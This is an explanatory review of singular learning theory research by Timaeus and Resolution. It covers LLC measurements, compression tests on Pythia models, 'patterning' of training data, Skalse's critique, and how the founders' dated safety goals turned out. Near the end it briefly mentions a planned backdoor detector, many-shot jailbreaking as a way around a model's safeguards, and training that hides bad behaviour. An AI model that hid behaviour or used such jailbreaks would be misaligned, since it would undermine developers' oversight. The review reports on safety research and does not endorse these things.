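Resolution still saw a need for their judgment. Someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving and which experiments to run, and Resolution suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It thought AI models did not yet judge these things as well as the best human researchers. It planned to bring such researchers together, have them make many choices between research directions, and collect data that could help models learn to choose better. Mistakes of judgment are also hard to catch, and Resolution was not confident that automation would work in time.

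This argument favours established mathematicians over students, which fits Resolution's hiring policy. But Resolution itself says that people acquire research judgment through long experience and intensive mentoring, and it does not plan to provide much of that. If every organisation hired this way, the supply of experienced people would eventually run out.

How much this matters depends on how long the human advantage lasts. Irving expects AI's intuition and planning to lag behind its ability at tasks with checkable answers, but not by years. On that view, a team starting now would do better to recruit mathematicians who can direct research immediately than to spend several years training students in SLT. If the lag is longer, the students will be needed. Resolution itself wrote that new ideas become more valuable when machines can carry them out.

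## Judging the research that the recruits produced

Scientific quality, usefulness in alignment and success at recruiting are separate standards for judging a research programme. There is fairly good evidence that SLT makes correct predictions about small networks, but much less that it has made any AI system safer.

### Tests in small networks

In February 2024, Timaeus reported accurate LLC estimates for deep linear networks. This was encouraging, but it did not settle whether the estimation method works for ordinary transformers, where there is no known value to check the estimates against.

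Hoogland and five co-authors then tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers, a language model with 3 million parameters and a network with 50,000 that learned linear regression. Both developed in stages. According to Timaeus, the loss changed only slightly in some stages while the LLC fell substantially, so someone watching only the loss could have missed those stages. The stages corresponded to patterns in the data, such as common word pairs and repeated sequences. Timaeus concluded that not all important structure forms in stages, but that enough does to make developmental interpretability viable, though two small networks are limited evidence for that conclusion.

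In a 2025 paper, George Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of individual attention heads in the same language model by letting only one head's weights vary at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. During training the heads took on different roles, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated patterns, and some partly specialised in computer code. The LLCs tracked these changes. In a 2024 interview with Filan, Hoogland also discussed using this refined LLC to find a new circuit, the "multigram circuit". Finding a new circuit is stronger evidence than matching structures people already knew.

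Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in the free energy formula. They trained transformers on tasks that each had a hidden linear rule. The transformer saw some inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. It could use ridge regression, a general method for fitting linear rules, or memorise the rules in its training set and work out which one applied. The memorising solution has a lower loss on the training tasks, but its LLC rises with the number of tasks.

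Timaeus reported that the networks memorised when there were few tasks and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalised and then switched to memorising. The free energy formula predicts this switch from a simple solution to a more complex one. However, the experiment used ordinary training, so the explanation still relies on the unproved assumption that results about the Bayesian posterior apply to a single training run.

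### Measuring larger models

By February 2025 Timaeus had estimated LLCs for models with billions of parameters. Timaeus called it "a remarkable empirical fact" that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even for large models. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and nobody knows the true values for models this large.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found an indirect check. If many settings near the trained one work equally well, one can round the weights coarsely without doing much harm, so a model with a low λ should be easy to compress. For a network with d weights and a permitted rise in loss of ε, an informal argument gives

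bits needed per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

If the permitted rise is 1/1,024, the logarithm is 10. A classical model with λ = d/2 then needs about 5 bits per weight, while a model with λ = d/10 needs about 1.

They tested the idea on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the estimated LLC and the compression limit was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They left some checkpoints out of the fits.

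The formula describes very small rises in loss, and a rise of 0.5 is large, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the formula. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledged that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. The estimates seem to measure something real about a large model, but reading them as exact values would be unwise.

An outside group, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), examined the method more closely in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They asked whether the parts of a network that matter most for a task are also the parts whose weights have the least freedom to move. They first identified a five-stage circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B by intervening on the network, then measured the loss landscape around all 144 of the model's components at all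 154 checkpoints.

Changes in a component's importance tended to correlate with changes in the curvature of the loss around it (median rank correlation 0.51), though much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The result supports a link between geometry and mechanism, but it doesn't show that SLT is needed to find that link, because curvature is an older and simpler measure than the LLC.

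Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler, which is supposed to explore the neighbourhood of the trained weights, moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull back towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior, the distribution the researchers had assumed at the start. Timaeus had said in 2025 that scaling up had removed its main concerns about whether the methods were practical. This finding reopens the question of what the estimates measure in large models.

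### Using the theory to change a network

Timaeus's next tool was the susceptibility, which in physics measures how strongly a system responds to a small outside change. Here it measures how part of a network would respond to a small shift in the training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) studies clusters of susceptibilities in language models. Gordon and colleagues found that half of the clusters in a 14-million-parameter model matched features found in a 70-million-parameter model with sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool.

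Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the calculation around to choose training data that would produce a desired structure. Let dh be a small change in the data, dμ the resulting change in the measured structure, and χ the table of susceptibilities. Then

dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result.

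In one experiment, the researchers used susceptibilities to find the words in the training text most closely tied to the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They then retrained the 3-million-parameter language model with these words counted zero, one, two or four times, using four models for each weight. The circuit almost never formed at a weight of zero, and it formed earlier and more strongly at weights of two and four. This is a fairly easy test, because a network whose training doesn't reward predicting repeats would probably fail to learn them whether or not the theory is right.

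In a harder experiment, they trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or just counting. To see which rule a model had learned, they tested it on the omitted sequences, where one that checked nesting would score near 1 and one that counted would score near 0.

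| Training data | Average score of 100 models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added sequences that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| With added sequences that have almost equal counts | 0.497 |

The almost-nested sequences raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as Wang and Murfet had predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The other sequences were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead they lowered the LLC of both solutions, nesting more than counting. The models still shifted in the intended direction, but not for the reason predicted. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes.

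This result is the closest the programme has come to the founders' original aim for alignment. Two models may behave identically in testing but differently afterwards, and the researchers changed which one they got without using any example that distinguished them. But they worked with brackets and already knew both rules. With a frontier model, developers would first have to identify the dangerous alternative.

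### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse attended the Berkeley summit and about six months later published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they have not seen. We would expect a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points badly, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits classifies new images well.

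Introductions to SLT had explained generalisation by suggesting that learning favours solutions with a low λ, that these solutions are simple, and that simple solutions generalise. Skalse objected to the second claim. Whether a low λ corresponds to a simple function depends on how a particular model's parameters produce its functions, which the general theory leaves out.

Skalse's example was a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

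f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. The constant is simpler, but Skalse wrote that x⁴ has the lower λ because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged.

The calculation does not support this. To reproduce either function, the machine has to get five coefficients right, and each adds 1/2 to λ. Where a coefficient should be zero, the excess loss is the square of a product, such as (θ₂θ₃)², which gives 1/2 as a²b² does. Where it should be 1, one can treat the whole product as a single coordinate, which also gives 1/2. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and the smaller log log n term in the free energy favours the constant.

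Skalse's general point survives, and a machine with two parameters is enough to show it:

f(x) = bx⁴ + (1 − b)a

When b = 1 the output is x⁴ whatever a is, so only one parameter has to be right and λ = 1/2. The output is the constant 1 only when b = 0 and a = 1, so both parameters have to be right and λ = 1. The volume of acceptable settings shrinks as ε^λ, where ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0.0001 the volume is roughly 0.01 around x⁴ and 0.0001 around the constant, so this machine is biased towards x⁴, the more complicated function.

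Murfet replied in the comments that he was not sure which function had the lower λ in an early version of the example, but he agreed that one could build a machine like the one Skalse had in mind. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. But he said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data, because it had few results specific to neural networks.

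He did think SLT made the second question more precise. In simplified form, its formula for the expected error on new data is

G ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss and ν is another quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a real step, but thought it more promising to study how parameters map to functions. There is evidence that far more settings of a neural network produce simple functions than complicated ones, and Skalse thinks this explains generalisation without SLT.

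Murfet also conceded that the public messaging had misled people into believing SLT had explained why neural networks generalise. He had met people who believed this at the Berkeley summit and elsewhere. He called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair and said misleading readers did the science "a disservice". Carroll, whose posts had introduced many readers to the subject, defended his title, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time, and he thought it reasonable to get attention first and add the qualifications later.

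That is a risky trade for a team that recruits scientists. Mathematicians read claims closely, and someone who joins because of a claimed explanation may leave after finding that it does not exist. The experiments with the LLC do not depend on this claim, and Skalse agreed that SLT could help explain phase transitions.

### Are phase transitions the right target?

In a review, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda published by Hoogland and colleagues one of the most interesting in alignment, but was not convinced that phase transitions should be at its centre and would have put generalisation there instead. Developers need to know when a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations, and a general theory might also help to infer human values from human behaviour. Kosoy wrote that if researchers found the pieces still missing, SLT would become "straightforwardly the theory for understanding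 deep learning". This is a more ambitious goal than the one Murfet defended against Skalse.

John Wentworth thought that Hoogland and colleagues had understated the importance of phase transitions. Between transitions, a model changes gradually, so observers can predict its behaviour by extrapolation and have time to respond. This extrapolation fails at transitions, so they are the most important points to detect for safety.

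Wentworth's argument is strongest for sudden changes, but Timaeus later found that the transitions it studied were not always fast when measured in training steps. A warning also has to come early enough to act on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" because researchers detect a transition after training and match it to an event they already know about. Nobody has shown that they can predict a transition. The warning system the founders hoped for does not exist yet, though the LLC could still help people study how a model developed.

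People also disagreed about how far theorems that assume unlimited data apply to real networks. Skalse thought the reliance on unlimited data was a serious weakness, since classical theory already explains generalisation when there is enough data. One commenter was less worried because he expected realistic networks to have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. He was probably Dmitry Vaintrob, since he cited joint work with Nina Rimsky (now Panickssery).

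His main concern was the difference between ordinary training and Bayesian sampling. Networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution is available, and he thought nobody could explain this without treating the two processes as very different. Skalse considered them similar enough in practice, so the critics of SLT disagreed about its main weakness. The commenter wanted experiments to settle such questions and was pleased that SLT researchers had moved in that direction.

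### What became of the promises

The founders attached dates to several of their goals, which makes it possible to check them.

| Date | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Concrete new alignment techniques within two years | New measurements by mid-2025; patterning in January 2026, tested on small models |
| February 2024 | Analyse the language model GPT-2 by the end of the year | Some work on its smallest version by mid-2024; estimates for far larger models by February 2025 |
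| February 2025 | Finish both projects with UK AISI by April | One never published; a paper from the other in October 2025 |
| February 2025 | Reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025 | The largest model in the work cited by Ji and colleagues in November 2026 has 9 billion |
| February 2025 | Safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months | No published example by the deadline |

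The founders did best on the technical goals they controlled most directly. They completed the studies of toy models and induction heads they had proposed on Manifund in 2023. A later Manifund report lists one part of this work as unfinished: sorting the weights at each transition into those that drive the change and those that respond to it.

The safety-related goals went less well. One project with UK AISI, called "singular psychometrics", investigated whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill. This would help evaluators, because the two models can get the same score. In early 2025 Hoogland wrote that the project was on track to finish by the end of March. In August 2026 he reported that Timaeus had not published it. Other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas, including item response theory,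 a method from educational testing, and this had made the project less valuable.

The other project was about how far a model can be compressed and what this means for theft, since a smaller file is easier to steal. It led to the paper by Urdshals and colleagues, which also included some of the remaining ideas from singular psychometrics. The main text covers the theory and the compression experiments but does not discuss theft, so the safety question that motivated the project remains open.

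Timaeus's 2024 funding appeal proposed other safety applications. One was a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Timaeus did not build it, but someone else independently built one with a closely related method. Timaeus also dropped a project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples to get around a model's safeguards, and studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026). Work on why training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it led to the position paper on training data and later to patterning. Hoogland said patterning was now being applied to biases in reward models, which score answers during training.

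Timaeus received only 12% of the money it asked for in that appeal, and research plans often change. Still, these projects would have disappointed a funder who expected a tested safety tool.

Resolution's founders judged in June 2026 that no theory nonprofit had yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale", and the published results support them. The founders had a reason to stress the limits of small organisations, but several of them were also judging their own work at Timaeus. They still counted Timaeus among the few groups that had connected pure theory with practical applications in billion-parameter models. Most of Timaeus's published work at that size consists of measurements, and its clearest successes in changing what a network learns come from much smaller models.
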